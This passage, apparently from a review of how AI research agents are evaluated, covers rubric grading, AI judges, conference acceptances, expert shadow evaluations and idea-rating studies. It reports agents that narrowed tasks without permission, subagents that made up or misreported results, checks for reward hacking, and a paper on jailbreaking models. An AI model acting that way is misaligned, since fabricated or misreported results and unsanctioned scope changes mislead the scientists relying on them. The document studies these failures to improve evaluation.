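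These counts don't describe the best agents. The paper describes the 64 runs as a sample from 105 runs by all nine agents, but its appendix lists runs by only seven agents, which at 15 papers each would account for all 105. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are missing, probably because they joined the study later. The habits may be less common in stronger agents, since only 6 of the 12 audited runs by GPT-5.6 Sol included a weak check, compared with all 52 by the six other agents. The count of 58 also includes some errors that the agent later corrected.

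Extra time didn't seem to help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran for a median of 19.5 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol for 2.9 hours, yet GPT-5.6 Sol's papers were much better. This comparison mostly shows that some agents are both slow and weak, but even within a single agent, longer runs scored no better than shorter ones.

### How much to read into a zero

Strict grading can turn a high pass rate on items into a low pass rate on papers. Suppose a rubric has 40 items and a paper has a 97.5% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Then

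P(passes all 40) = 0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 0.36

so nearly two-thirds of these rather good papers would fail. The number 40 is only an illustration, but the pattern is similar for any long rubric.

| Chance of passing each item | Passes all 40 | Passes at least 36 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 83.6% | 0.08% | 19% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 63% |
| 97.5% | 36% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 67% | over 99.9% |

The first row uses GPT-6 Astra's average on the direction items. At that rate, about one paper in 1,300 would pass every item, so zero passes in 15 attempts is the expected result given the item scores. Real items aren't independent, since one abandoned experiment may cause five failures at once. This clustering lets more papers pass every item than the formula predicts, but the general effect remains.

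A zero therefore can't distinguish an agent that narrowly misses from one that comes nowhere near passing, and the item scores are much better for that. Fifteen attempts is also a small sample, since an agent with a true success rate of 18% would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 15. In practice, the zero does show that a scientist who gave one of these directions to one of these agents in late 2026 should not have expected a paper that needed no further work.

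The study graded no human-written papers in the same way, so it doesn't show how people would have done. They might do badly too, since researchers also forget to save logs and their code doesn't always match what they wrote. An easy first test would be to grade the 15 original papers, with whatever code and records survive, against suitable versions of the integrity rubrics. A better but more expensive test would be to give some of the directions to doctoral students, with the same instructions and the same list of files to hand in. If the students passed half the time, the AI score of zero would be damning, but if they also scored zero, the result would mostly reflect the rubric.

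The grading also lacks a reference solution as a control, because nobody has one for an open problem. In a direction on simulating metals, the strongest outcome requires a new method to match the accuracy of an old one with at most half the training data, and perhaps no method of the permitted kind can do that. Some of the 83 papers that missed their scientific targets may have had impossible ones. This doesn't excuse the integrity failures, since an agent can always report truthfully that its method didn't work.

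Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard uses the more usual kind of task. Scientists contribute workflows they have already run, with a reference solution and automatic tests, and GPT-6 Astra solves 68.1% of them. The gap between that score and zero exaggerates the difference between prepared and open work, because a whole paper can fail in many more ways than one workflow.

### The judge is also a contestant

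GPT-6 Astra graded the papers and also came first. AI judges have known biases, and it may have favored work that resembles its own. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics and also competed, but its scores don't show an advantage from this. Snorkel AI's leaderboard also ranks GPT-6 Astra first on tasks graded by programs, with Claude Opus 5.5 second at 63.3%. GPT-6 Astra therefore probably deserved first place, but its lead could still be inflated. Having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade all 135 papers would test this directly.

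*Into the Unknown* checked its grading against human experts. Each original paper's author received three AI-written follow-ups, by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without being told which agent wrote which. The author said whether each follow-up met the direction, what major weaknesses a reviewer would see in it, and how its quality and impact compared with the original. The team then split these answers into separate criticisms and checked whether each one appeared in the rubrics and in the judge's verdicts.

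| Question to the expert | Criticisms | Covered by a rubric item | Judge agreed, if covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it meet the direction? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| How good is it compared with the original? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

Multiplying the last row's percentages gives 48%, so the automatic grading caught only about half of the points experts raised about scientific quality. One expert complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method. The judge had rated the same passages as substantive because they included all the comparisons with earlier methods. The benchmark's makers accept this limit and leave such judgements to human reviewers.

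Even the perfect agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison starts from the experts' criticisms, so it tests whether the judge misses faults that experts see. It hardly tests whether the judge invents faults, because a judge that failed every item would agree with every criticism. False alarms are the most important error to rule out when everybody fails the benchmark. The experts also read nothing by GPT-6 Astra, so their answers can't show whether it favours its own work.

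The team also tested how consistently a judge grades by having two models grade the same 52 papers four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. On single direction items, Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent, at 94.9% compared with 89.7% for GPT-6 Astra. This is another effect of strict grading, in which one changed item can change a paper's overall grade. GPT-6 Astra's changes were more often on papers that had already failed for other reasons, so they didn't affect the overall grade.

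### When the best work leaves the set direction

Graders using a rubric written in advance can only reward what its author thought of. Suppose the chemist's direction is to show how growing platinum particles deactivate the catalyst, and the rubric requires particle sizes at five temperatures. An agent that finds after two days that the particles aren't growing, and that sulfur is deactivating the catalyst instead, has learned something very useful to the chemist. But under strict grading, its paper fails unless the agent also measures particle sizes at the other temperatures.

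*Into the Unknown* partly anticipates this problem. One draft prohibited any change to a neural network's structure beyond a single component. The edited version allows other changes if the agent discloses them, tests their effect separately and compares methods under equal computing budgets. This is a sensible pattern for such rubrics because it lets an agent depart from the plan but regulates how it does so.

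Grading against a scientist's conditions doesn't entirely solve the problem of evaluating open research. The audit faulted agents for narrowing the task without permission, while granting that such changes can be reasonable in research. A human researcher would ask the scientist first. The benchmark has no such step, so it can't separate an agent that cuts corners from one that changes the task because it has noticed something about the problem. For now this probably makes little difference to the results, because so many papers failed on honesty and missing records. It will matter more as agents improve, since better agents are more likely to have good reasons for departing from the plan.

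### Other substitutes for an answer key

Earlier benchmarks mostly took the answer from research that people had already finished. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, arranged their rubrics for replicating machine-learning papers as trees: a large goal splits into smaller ones until each is easy to mark. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), which uses part of the benchmark, describes how an AI judge marks the smallest items as met or unmet and combines them by weight. At each branch,

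score = sum of (weight × score of each part) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose writing the code has weight 2 and a score of 0.8, running the experiments has weight 1 and a score of 0, and matching the results has weight 2 and a score of 0. The total is 1.6 ÷ 5, or 32%, even though none of the paper's results were replicated. Weighted scores can therefore give a useless result about a third of the credit of a useful one, which is the opposite error to that of strict grading. The best agent in 2025, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%, which is weak evidence about current models. But Starace and colleagues also had people with machine-learning doctorates attempt part of the benchmark, and the models didn't outperform them. *Into the Unknown* has no such comparison.

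A published finding can also serve as the answer key for an open-ended question. *HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) started from 22 recent papers in *Nature* and *Cell* about gene activity in single cells. Language models extracted ten candidate findings from each paper, and human reviewers kept only those they could reproduce by running code. That left 41 findings from 13 papers, which became 50 open-ended questions. An agent receives the dataset and a question, such as how certain immune signals change in ageing muscle, and has to plan the analysis itself.

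GPT-4o then breaks both the agent's answer and the published one into single facts, compares them, and gives a mark from 1 to 5. An answer earns a 5 only if it contains every published fact and contradicts none. The best model in the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 2.58. When 11 researchers marked 25 of the answers themselves, their most common mark was within one point of GPT-4o's for 23 of them, and the two sets of marks had a rank correlation of 0.93. This is better evidence for an AI judge than *Into the Unknown* has on scientific quality, and the likely reason is that the judge had an answer to compare with. (A one-point error is still large when the best two models are only half a point apart.)

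In this scheme an agent that finds something true and new in the data loses nothing, but it gains nothing either. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) objects to answer keys for this reason, and tries to do almost without one. Its 40 tasks come from published studies in ten fields, but the agent sees only the data and a neutral goal, and decides for itself what to claim. An AI judge marks each claim on 29 items worth 100 points in total: 45 for evidence that a reader can trace from data to conclusion, 15 for robustness, 15 for controls, 10 for holding up on independent data, 10 for novelty and 5 for falsifiability. The score for a task is

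0.60 × best claim + 0.20 × second-best claim + bonuses − penalty for false claims

with up to 10 bonus points for having several decent claims and up to 10 for finding what the original study found.

Four agents, all running the same model, scored between 58.4 and 60.3. They earned about 80% of the points for traceable evidence and 85% of those for novelty, but only 11–16% for controls and 9–14% for robustness. With a failing catalyst, for example, they would document clearly that sulfur readings rise as activity falls, but would not run the catalyst on clean gas to check whether sulfur was the cause.

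That sort of report can score well under the formula. Two claims with full marks for traceability and novelty and nothing else would get 55 points each and add 0.8 × 55 = 44 points to the task score, almost exactly what the agents' best two claims added on average. With bonuses, a report could reach 60 without a single control, so a total near 60 isn't reassuring, and the separate scores are more useful. Those scores are still provisional, because the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the judge was a compressed model, both with reasoning switched off. *TruthInsightBench* leaves a comparison with the full version of the judge to future work.

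The last substitute is a scientist's own solution. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, took a project that uses light to control chosen neurons in fruit flies and measures how the flies' walking changes. They divided it into seven stages, from tracking flies on video to the final statistics. Where correct labels exist, the agent passes if

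agent's score ≥ (1 − ε) × scientist's score

and where they don't, it passes if

largest difference between the agent's outputs and the scientist's ≤ ε

Domain scientists helped set the tolerance ε, which depends on the stage. Checking the agent's work against this tolerance is an almost direct test of whether a colleague could use it in place of the scientist's own.

Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 did well on several single stages, but the final statistics failed in all 12 attempts at the whole project. For locating points on the flies' bodies, agents had labelled examples and a score to improve, and 9 of 11 runs submitted their best version. For tracking whole flies, they had no such score, and 6 of 8 runs submitted a version worse than an earlier one; 4 of those were worse than the first. Because the project and the agents were the same, this is unusually direct evidence that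 agents do worse when they must decide for themselves what counts as good, though tracking whole flies may simply be harder.

A scientist's solution isn't a perfect reference. While preparing the tasks, Horstmann and colleagues found bugs in the scientists' code that peer review had missed. Under the second formula, an agent that avoided such a bug could fail because its answer was correct. The researchers also suggest, but didn't try, a better way to choose ε, which is to have two scientists solve the same stage independently and measure how far apart their answers are. That would work for the positions of a fly's legs, but it might not for the failing catalyst, because if one chemist blamed sulfur and the other carbon, no value of ε would make their answers equivalent.

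## Expert judgement of finished papers: blind reviewers and original authors

Scientists can judge work that has no answer key by reading the finished paper. At an AI conference, several researchers review each submission without knowing who wrote it, score it, and recommend accepting or rejecting it. A developer can submit an AI system's papers to the same process. If the reviewers accept one, the system has met a standard that human researchers care about. How much this shows about the system depends on how much people helped it and how consistent the reviewers are.

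### Two acceptances and the people behind them

In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested the second version of the AI Scientist by submitting three of its papers, with the organisers' permission, to a workshop on disappointing results at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed beforehand.

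Nobody edited the system's text, code or results, but people supplied some of the judgement by choosing the questions and recognising the good results. The system proposed about twenty ideas, then about twenty more after the team asked for practical applications. The team picked three of these ideas, ran the whole system several times on each, and submitted the best paper from each set of runs. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out. They had the reasonable aim of finding out whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would.

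The workshop's standard was also fairly low. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a later report on the same system, gives the workshop's acceptance rate as 70%. At that rate, three typical submissions would produce about two acceptances on average, with a 22% chance of one or none. The system's one acceptance out of three is therefore slightly below average, though that could easily be bad luck.

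The successful paper tested a way to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and concluded that it didn't help. The team examined the code and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%. This is a serious fault in a study of new combinations, because a network could have memorised many of the answers. The team also found a figure that contradicted the text. Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions these problems. One reviewer rated their confidence 2 out of 5, which on that form means they quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

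An AI system called Zochi met a higher standard in May 2025. Its developer, Intology, announced in *zochi publishes a paper* that ACL, the leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by Zochi for its main proceedings. ACL had accepted 21.3% of submissions the year before, and Zochi's paper had a final review score in the top 8.2%. The paper describes a method for "jailbreaking" language models, or getting them to do things their developers trained them to refuse.

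Intology says that people gave Zochi only the general topic, but Intology's staff made the figures, corrected small errors, checked all the results and code, and wrote the replies to the reviewers. ICLR workshops had also accepted an earlier version of the paper. The later acceptance is therefore evidence about Zochi working with a careful team. Jailbreaking also suits an AI system because the system can measure how often an attack works (97% of the time against GPT-4, in this case) and keep improving it. The core problem was therefore closer to a well-defined one, like the binding energy, than to an ill-defined one, like the dying catalyst.

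### What one acceptance is worth

NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, tested its own reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by giving some submissions to two committees that worked independently. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, summarise the results. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Yamada and colleagues give the counts for 2021:

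| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 462 |

The committees disagreed on 203 of these 764 papers, or 27%. If each had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 39%, so reviewing is better than a lottery, but not enormously better. For a developer with one accepted paper, the more useful numbers are

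P(second accepts, if first accepted) = 99 ÷ 206 ≈ 48%

P(second accepts, if first rejected) = 96 ÷ 558 ≈ 17%

An acceptance is some evidence of quality, since it makes a second acceptance almost three times as likely. But a paper that one committee rejected still had about a one-in-six chance of being accepted by the other. A single acceptance can't distinguish a system that regularly writes good papers from one that got lucky, especially if the developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. These figures come from human-written papers at a selective conference, so they are only a rough guide to workshops and to papers written by AI.

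Replacing the human reviewers with an AI reviewer doesn't solve the problem. Yamada and colleagues built one from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and compared its verdicts with ICLR's decisions on papers from 2025. They measured

balanced accuracy = (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects) ÷ 2

The AI reviewer scored 66%, the same as a NeurIPS committee judged against the other committee's decisions. But the NeurIPS committee rejected 52% of the papers the other had accepted and accepted 17% of those it had rejected, while the AI reviewer rejected 17% of the papers ICLR had accepted and accepted 52% of those it had rejected. The comparison isn't exact, because the papers came from different conferences. Still, the AI reviewer seems a good deal worse than people at avoiding passing bad papers, which is the main concern when testing a research agent.

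### Asking people who have already worked on the question

Kirgis and Kapoor's team, based mainly at Princeton University, proposed a different use of experts in August 2026. Suppose the chemist has spent a year finding out why the platinum catalyst dies but hasn't published the answer. An agent could take on the same question with no way to look up the result. The chemist could then grade its report, knowing from experience which explanations seem promising and turn out to be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent shadows the original study. It works as follows:

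1. The authors of an unpublished paper write out its central question and some background, without hinting at which approach to try. They also advise on how much computing the question needs.
2. The agent receives the question, a computer with access to the web, and a budget of time and money.
3. The agent does the research and writes a paper, collecting AI reviews of its drafts along the way.
4. The original authors grade the paper on a conference review form.
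5. The evaluators read the agent's logs to find out how it arrived at the result.

The team used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Personas asks whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The TabPFN paper is about a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when such a model becomes much less accurate on new data. The alarm had to work without the correct answers for the new data, and it had to use a property specific to this type of model.

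Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had $3,000 in model credits and separate credits for the processors that ran the experiments. The agents originally had five days, but the team gave them a sixth day after both handed in drafts that had failed their own reviews. The team also fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked both agents to rewrite their papers to be more readable, but gave them no help with the research.

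### Two rejections and some good engineering

David Africa of the AI Security Institute graded the Personas agent's paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto graded the TabPFN agent's.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

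David Africa called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had picked five traits by hand, such as cheerful and verbose, and the results didn't hold up when it extended the list to ten. It trained the model on text full of words typical of the traits, then measured the traits mainly by counting such words in the model's output, so a high count might mean only that the model had picked up some vocabulary.

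The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The alarm the agent proposed instead was very close to published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

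Nguyen also confirmed, from experience in the field, that the signals the agent had tried don't work. Few blind reviewers would know this, because researchers seldom publish their failed attempts. Such knowledge is probably the best reason to ask the original authors.

The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the problem to a missing directory and fixed it. The literature reviews impressed both reviewers, although the finished papers cited far fewer works than the originals did (36 against 69 for TabPFN, and 16 against 52 for Personas). The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas. The Personas agent produced one minor finding of interest. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found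 that training it only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

The team read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, which it defined as deceiving the reviewer with an attractive but unsupported result. Both agents started with more appealing claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents, to which each main agent delegated work, made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. It had explicit instructions to double-check their work, so other agents may be less careful.

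### Five ways the research went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours on the logs and sorted the failures into five kinds, which overlap quite a bit.

The agents had poor judgement about what publishable research requires. They tested ambitious hypotheses on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data, and when a weak test found nothing, they presented the null result as a discovery. The six failed signals in the TabPFN paper are an example, and might have been worth a paragraph in a paper on another topic.

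The agents were also uncreative when a study ran into trouble. After a negative test, the Personas agent mostly made smaller claims, where a researcher might redesign the test or look at the question from another angle. David Africa observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

Neither agent went back to the beginning to look for a new idea, though it could have done so without already having one. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours. It used the more than a hundred hours left before the original deadline to build the case that nothing would work. It often used subagents for other jobs, and could have started one with no memory of the failed attempts.

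Both agents managed their time and money badly. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its model credits and the TabPFN agent about 40%, even though they could check their budgets at any time and had instructions to use what remained. One declared itself finished seven hours before a deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models' estimates of how long work takes come from human writing, and don't account for a model's ability to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

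Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. They were supposed to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The Personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had a credit for a paid AI review, which one never used.

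The team drew up these five categories after reading the logs, so the runs illustrate the categories without testing them. Some team members attribute the failures to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents committed to an early belief and reasoned badly from there. Most of the failures recurred when the team repeated the TabPFN task with a different model and scaffold, so they aren't specific to one model.

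### Good criticism that changed little

Each agent could send its draft to a reviewer subagent that received only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the experts found later. Nguyen thought the TabPFN agent had made "a huge leap" from a few failed signals to a general conclusion. The AI reviewer had already written that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't rule out an advantage. David Africa complained that the traits in the other paper looked hand-picked, a word the AI reviewer had also used.

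The agents therefore received the right criticism but carried on anyway. One reason is that the reviews listed fatal faults beside trivial ones, and the agents gave them about equal weight. Another is that adding a caveat is the easiest way to answer a reviewer. If a reviewer told an agent that its evidence against sulfur was weak, the agent could honestly write "sulfur may contribute" without running the catalyst on clean gas, but that wouldn't help the chemist.

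The reviews were also too lenient. Most were "Weak Reject", which suggests that a paper needs a little more work, while the experts rejected both papers outright. One of the outside AI review tools even recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this too much weight in their final reports. Requiring a paper probably didn't help, because an agent with no way to report failure had good reason to present the failure as a negative result.

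The reviews made the Personas agent's paper more accurate but not more interesting. After a score of 3 out of 10, the agent ran the stronger experiments that its reviewer had demanded. One of them, a fair comparison with a rival method, overturned the paper's main claim. On the extra day, the agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed, and it recorded the failure.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if models judge research better than they produce it, developers could speed up progress by training them against their own reviews. But the two runs can't show that the AI reviewer recognises quality, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. Such a reviewer would have agreed with ICLR on 56% of the 2025 papers in the o4-mini test. A simple first check would be to give the AI reviewer the two original papers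 as well, without saying which were the originals.

### What collaborators expected, and a second agent

Twelve of the study's collaborators made forecasts before seeing any results. They knew how the agents would work but not the research questions. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would produce a paper the original authors would rate at least a weak accept, and individual forecasts ranged from 10% or less to 95%. If each paper had an independent 30% chance, both would fail about half the time (0.7² = 0.49), so the two rejections are only weak evidence against the median forecast, though they are stronger evidence against the 95% forecast.

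Ten of the twelve forecasters expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't, and seven named creativity and judgement as the most likely cause of failure, which fits what happened. But on the whole they underestimated the agents' engineering, even though they study these systems for a living. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about specific events expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, and neither agent did. Seven of the eleven expected cherry-picked results. The team found no sign that the main agents had misrepresented data to make a result more attractive, though David Africa thought the Personas results reflected choices made after the fact.

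To check whether the failures were specific to one model and scaffold, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The time limit and budget were the same. If the agent stopped early, the software sent it a new AI review and made it continue, so it couldn't leave its budget unspent as the others had. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of that went to testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

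The team reported that the result had much the same faults, including experiments that were too small and no new contribution. But unlike the earlier agent, which had relied almost entirely on artificial changes, this agent found and used a dataset with real ones. It also wrote down its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly.

### How much weight two rejections can bear

Zero acceptances out of two is very little data, since an agent that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing twice. The low scores and the similar logs are better evidence than the count. The team saw the same failures in five runs, including the repeat and two earlier trial runs, but those runs covered only two questions, both of which required a new method. Kirgis and colleagues accept that agents might do better on research that takes smaller steps.

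A more serious worry is that the reviewers had their own solutions in mind and knew that an AI had written the papers. In a side note he would have left out of a formal review, David Africa remarked that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". This shows a bias towards the reviewers' own solutions, since an agent shouldn't have to find the same point. Both reviewers also co-authored the study, and Stephan Rabanser, who helped run it, co-wrote the original TabPFN paper.

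However, the main criticisms don't depend on anyone's preferred solution. For example, six failures don't prove a general impossibility, and the AI reviewer had made the same objection without knowing the original paper. The team published the expert reviews so that others could judge them, but withheld the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs because the original was not yet public. A better test would give outside specialists the agent's paper and the original together, with authorship hidden. It would also show how the originals score, which matters because they were only submissions themselves, and by NeurIPS's own figures even a good submission can easily be rejected.

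Cong Lu, one of the creators of the AI Scientist, told *Nature* that the agents had too few guardrails and that a stricter scaffold, like the AI Scientist's, would easily fix some of the problems. The comments appear in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of *Nature*'s news story. Lu's claim is plausible for the page limit and the unused credits. OpenClaw also had a bug that forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the Personas agent five times, and each restart lost some of the agent's working memory. But the two papers were about equally poor despite the difference in restarts, and Codex, which didn't have this bug, did little better.

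A stricter scaffold also changes what the evaluation measures. The AI Scientist's software divides the experiments into four stages and determines when each one ends. The system can't finish tuning, for instance, until its results are stable on at least two datasets. That rule would probably have helped the Personas agent, but it relies on the programmer's judgement rather than the model's. The difference matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether the model can manage research by itself, though not to a chemist who only wants to know why the catalyst stopped working.

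The lack of a human comparison is a bigger gap, because the original authors worked for months, and nobody gave a person six days and $3,000 to attempt either question. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left time and money unused, that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments and not their number, and that each agent had only one question from a longer paper. These are good reasons to think the agents wouldn't have succeeded with another week, but they don't show that a capable researcher would have succeeded in six days.

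The team's views could also have affected the results. Kapoor and Narayanan, who see a growing gap between checkable and open-ended work, helped to lead the study, and its core members include well-known sceptics of runaway AI progress. The team discloses this and recruited collaborators who disagree with them. Repeating the evaluation under someone with the opposite expectations would still be more useful than any disclosure.

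The results are also for agents from mid-2026. In August the team planned further runs on more papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, all of which now have successors. The team had been unable to test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic deliberately limits that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Even if later runs scored better, they would not test what Kapoor calls research taste, the ability to choose a question worth asking, because the authors supply the question.

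Mohammed Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method in the natural sciences. According to Kirgis and colleagues, specialised AI systems wrote full research papers, and experts compared each one with an original study. The title, *Real science is harder than benchmarks*, summarises the conclusion. The experts hadn't written the originals, so they had no solution of their own to defend, but they also lacked the authors' knowledge of what had failed. The originals were also already public, which creates a risk of contamination that unpublished papers avoid.

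## Rating research ideas before anyone has tried them

Scientists supplied the questions for the agents in the last two sections, so those tests couldn't show whether an agent can think of something worth investigating. A simple and quick way to find out is to ask a system for ideas and have experts rate them. In two of the studies below, a scientist needed about 15 minutes to rate five hypotheses, while a researcher needed about 103 hours to carry out a single idea.

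*Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026), a philosophy paper, distinguishes shaping research goals from pursuing goals already set. Idea ratings usually test only part of goal-shaping. If a chemist asks a tool why a platinum catalyst loses activity and then rates the ten causes it suggests, the ratings don't test whether the tool can choose a good question, because the chemist chose it.

### The usual scales

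In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), raters scored ideas on four common scales. They rated novelty, feasibility and probability of being true from 1 to 9, and how likely they would be to study the idea for a new paper from 1 to 7. A 1 for novelty means that the idea only rephrases the background. Feasibility measures how easily the rater can picture an experiment to test the idea. A 5 for probability means that the idea is as likely to be true as false.

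Ideas often score well on one scale and badly on another. "Sulfur is blocking the platinum" would score well on feasibility and probability but badly on novelty. "Vibration from a nearby pump is shaking the particles loose" is more novel, about as easy to test, and probably wrong. Averaging the scores would make the two ideas look alike, which is a good reason to keep the scores separate, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recommends. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) plotted expert ratings from an earlier study and found that more novel ideas tended to get lower marks for feasibility. A system designed only for novelty may therefore propose ideas that nobody can carry out.

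### What 6,749 scientists thought of ideas based on their own papers

Bao and colleagues started with 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before journal publication) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's background, central puzzle and hypotheses. Another 26 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, received only the background and puzzle, and each proposed as many hypotheses as the paper had. Each participating author rated five of these hypotheses.

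The team invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 (6%) took part. Of these, 5,259 provided the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They closely resembled the non-respondents in seniority, output and earlier use of AI, but people with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to reply. The raters also knew the ideas came from AI.

One puzzle was why studies disagree about whether gut bacteria shorten or lengthen the lives of fruit flies. The authors hypothesized that the effect depends on how much protein the flies eat. OpenAI's o4-mini produced the hypothesis that bacteria shorten life by speeding up damage to the gut wall. Google's Gemma 3 12B produced a null hypothesis (a prediction that an expected effect doesn't exist), which was that bacteria have no effect once the flies get the same nutrients.

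Human authors proposed a null hypothesis in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In a sample of 10,000 papers, the human rate was 1.03%, compared with 0.33% for the highest-scoring model and 0.02% for OpenAI's o3. When the human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did in 90.6% of cases. This could matter for the catalyst, since a chemist might save weeks by testing the idea that sulfur is not involved.

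The paper's title emphasizes a small difference, between about one paper in a hundred and almost none. The prompt also told the models to propose "publishable" hypotheses, and null results are hard to publish. Removing that word would be an easy way to test whether it steered the models away from null results. Some authors probably also had an advantage over the models because they had preliminary results that pointed to a null.

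Models that answer without reasoning step by step produced a narrow range of ideas, and different models often suggested similar ones. Reasoning models' ideas varied about as much as the authors' own. Since the leading models now reason, narrowness is probably a smaller problem than before. But nulls are still missing, as no reasoning model in the 10,000-paper sample proposed one more than 0.05% of the time.

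### Why scientists liked some ideas more than others

Scientists' willingness to pursue an idea was most strongly associated with how probable they thought it was. When a scientist rated one idea a point more probable than another, with the other ratings equal, willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher. The difference was 0.13 for an extra point of feasibility and 0.12 for an extra point of novelty. Senior scientists were slightly less willing to pursue any of the ideas, although they didn't rate them significantly lower on the other scales.

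Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own hypotheses, rating them more feasible and more probable but less novel. Some of this preference may be bias, as Bao and colleagues treat it, but the raters had already finished the research in question. A chemist who has just shown that sulfur deactivates the catalyst is right to give a high probability to an AI's hypothesis that it does. The survey can't distinguish such knowledge from fondness for one's own ideas.

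### AI judges of novelty

An AI judge that could replace the scientists would save evaluators a lot of time. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same scales and compared their ratings with the experts'. The correlation never exceeded 0.35 on any scale, so the models' ratings explained at most about 12% of the variation in the experts' ratings. The models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the experts were often harsh. Telling the models to use extreme scores barely helped.

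Some of the disagreement must come from the experts, though. A typical idea had ratings from only one scientist, so the study can't show how well two experts would have agreed.

The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 in DeepSeek-R1's case and 6.67 to 4.36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. This looks like favouritism, but the judges might be partly right. No human rated the authors' hypotheses for comparison, and human experts in an earlier blind study also found AI ideas more novel.

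There is other evidence that novel-sounding ideas fool AI judges. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a test called HindSight, which compared AI judges' ratings with what researchers later published. The judges overvalued novel-sounding ideas that didn't turn into influential work. (A good idea can also fail to turn into anything because nobody tries it.)

### A model trained to predict the ratings

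Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model, which gives each idea a score meant to reflect human preferences. They took pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated differently and used the formula

P(scientist prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If idea A scores 0.8 higher than idea B, the model predicts that the scientist will prefer A 69% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the scientists' actual preferences more likely. It can also require a larger score gap between ideas whose ratings were further apart.

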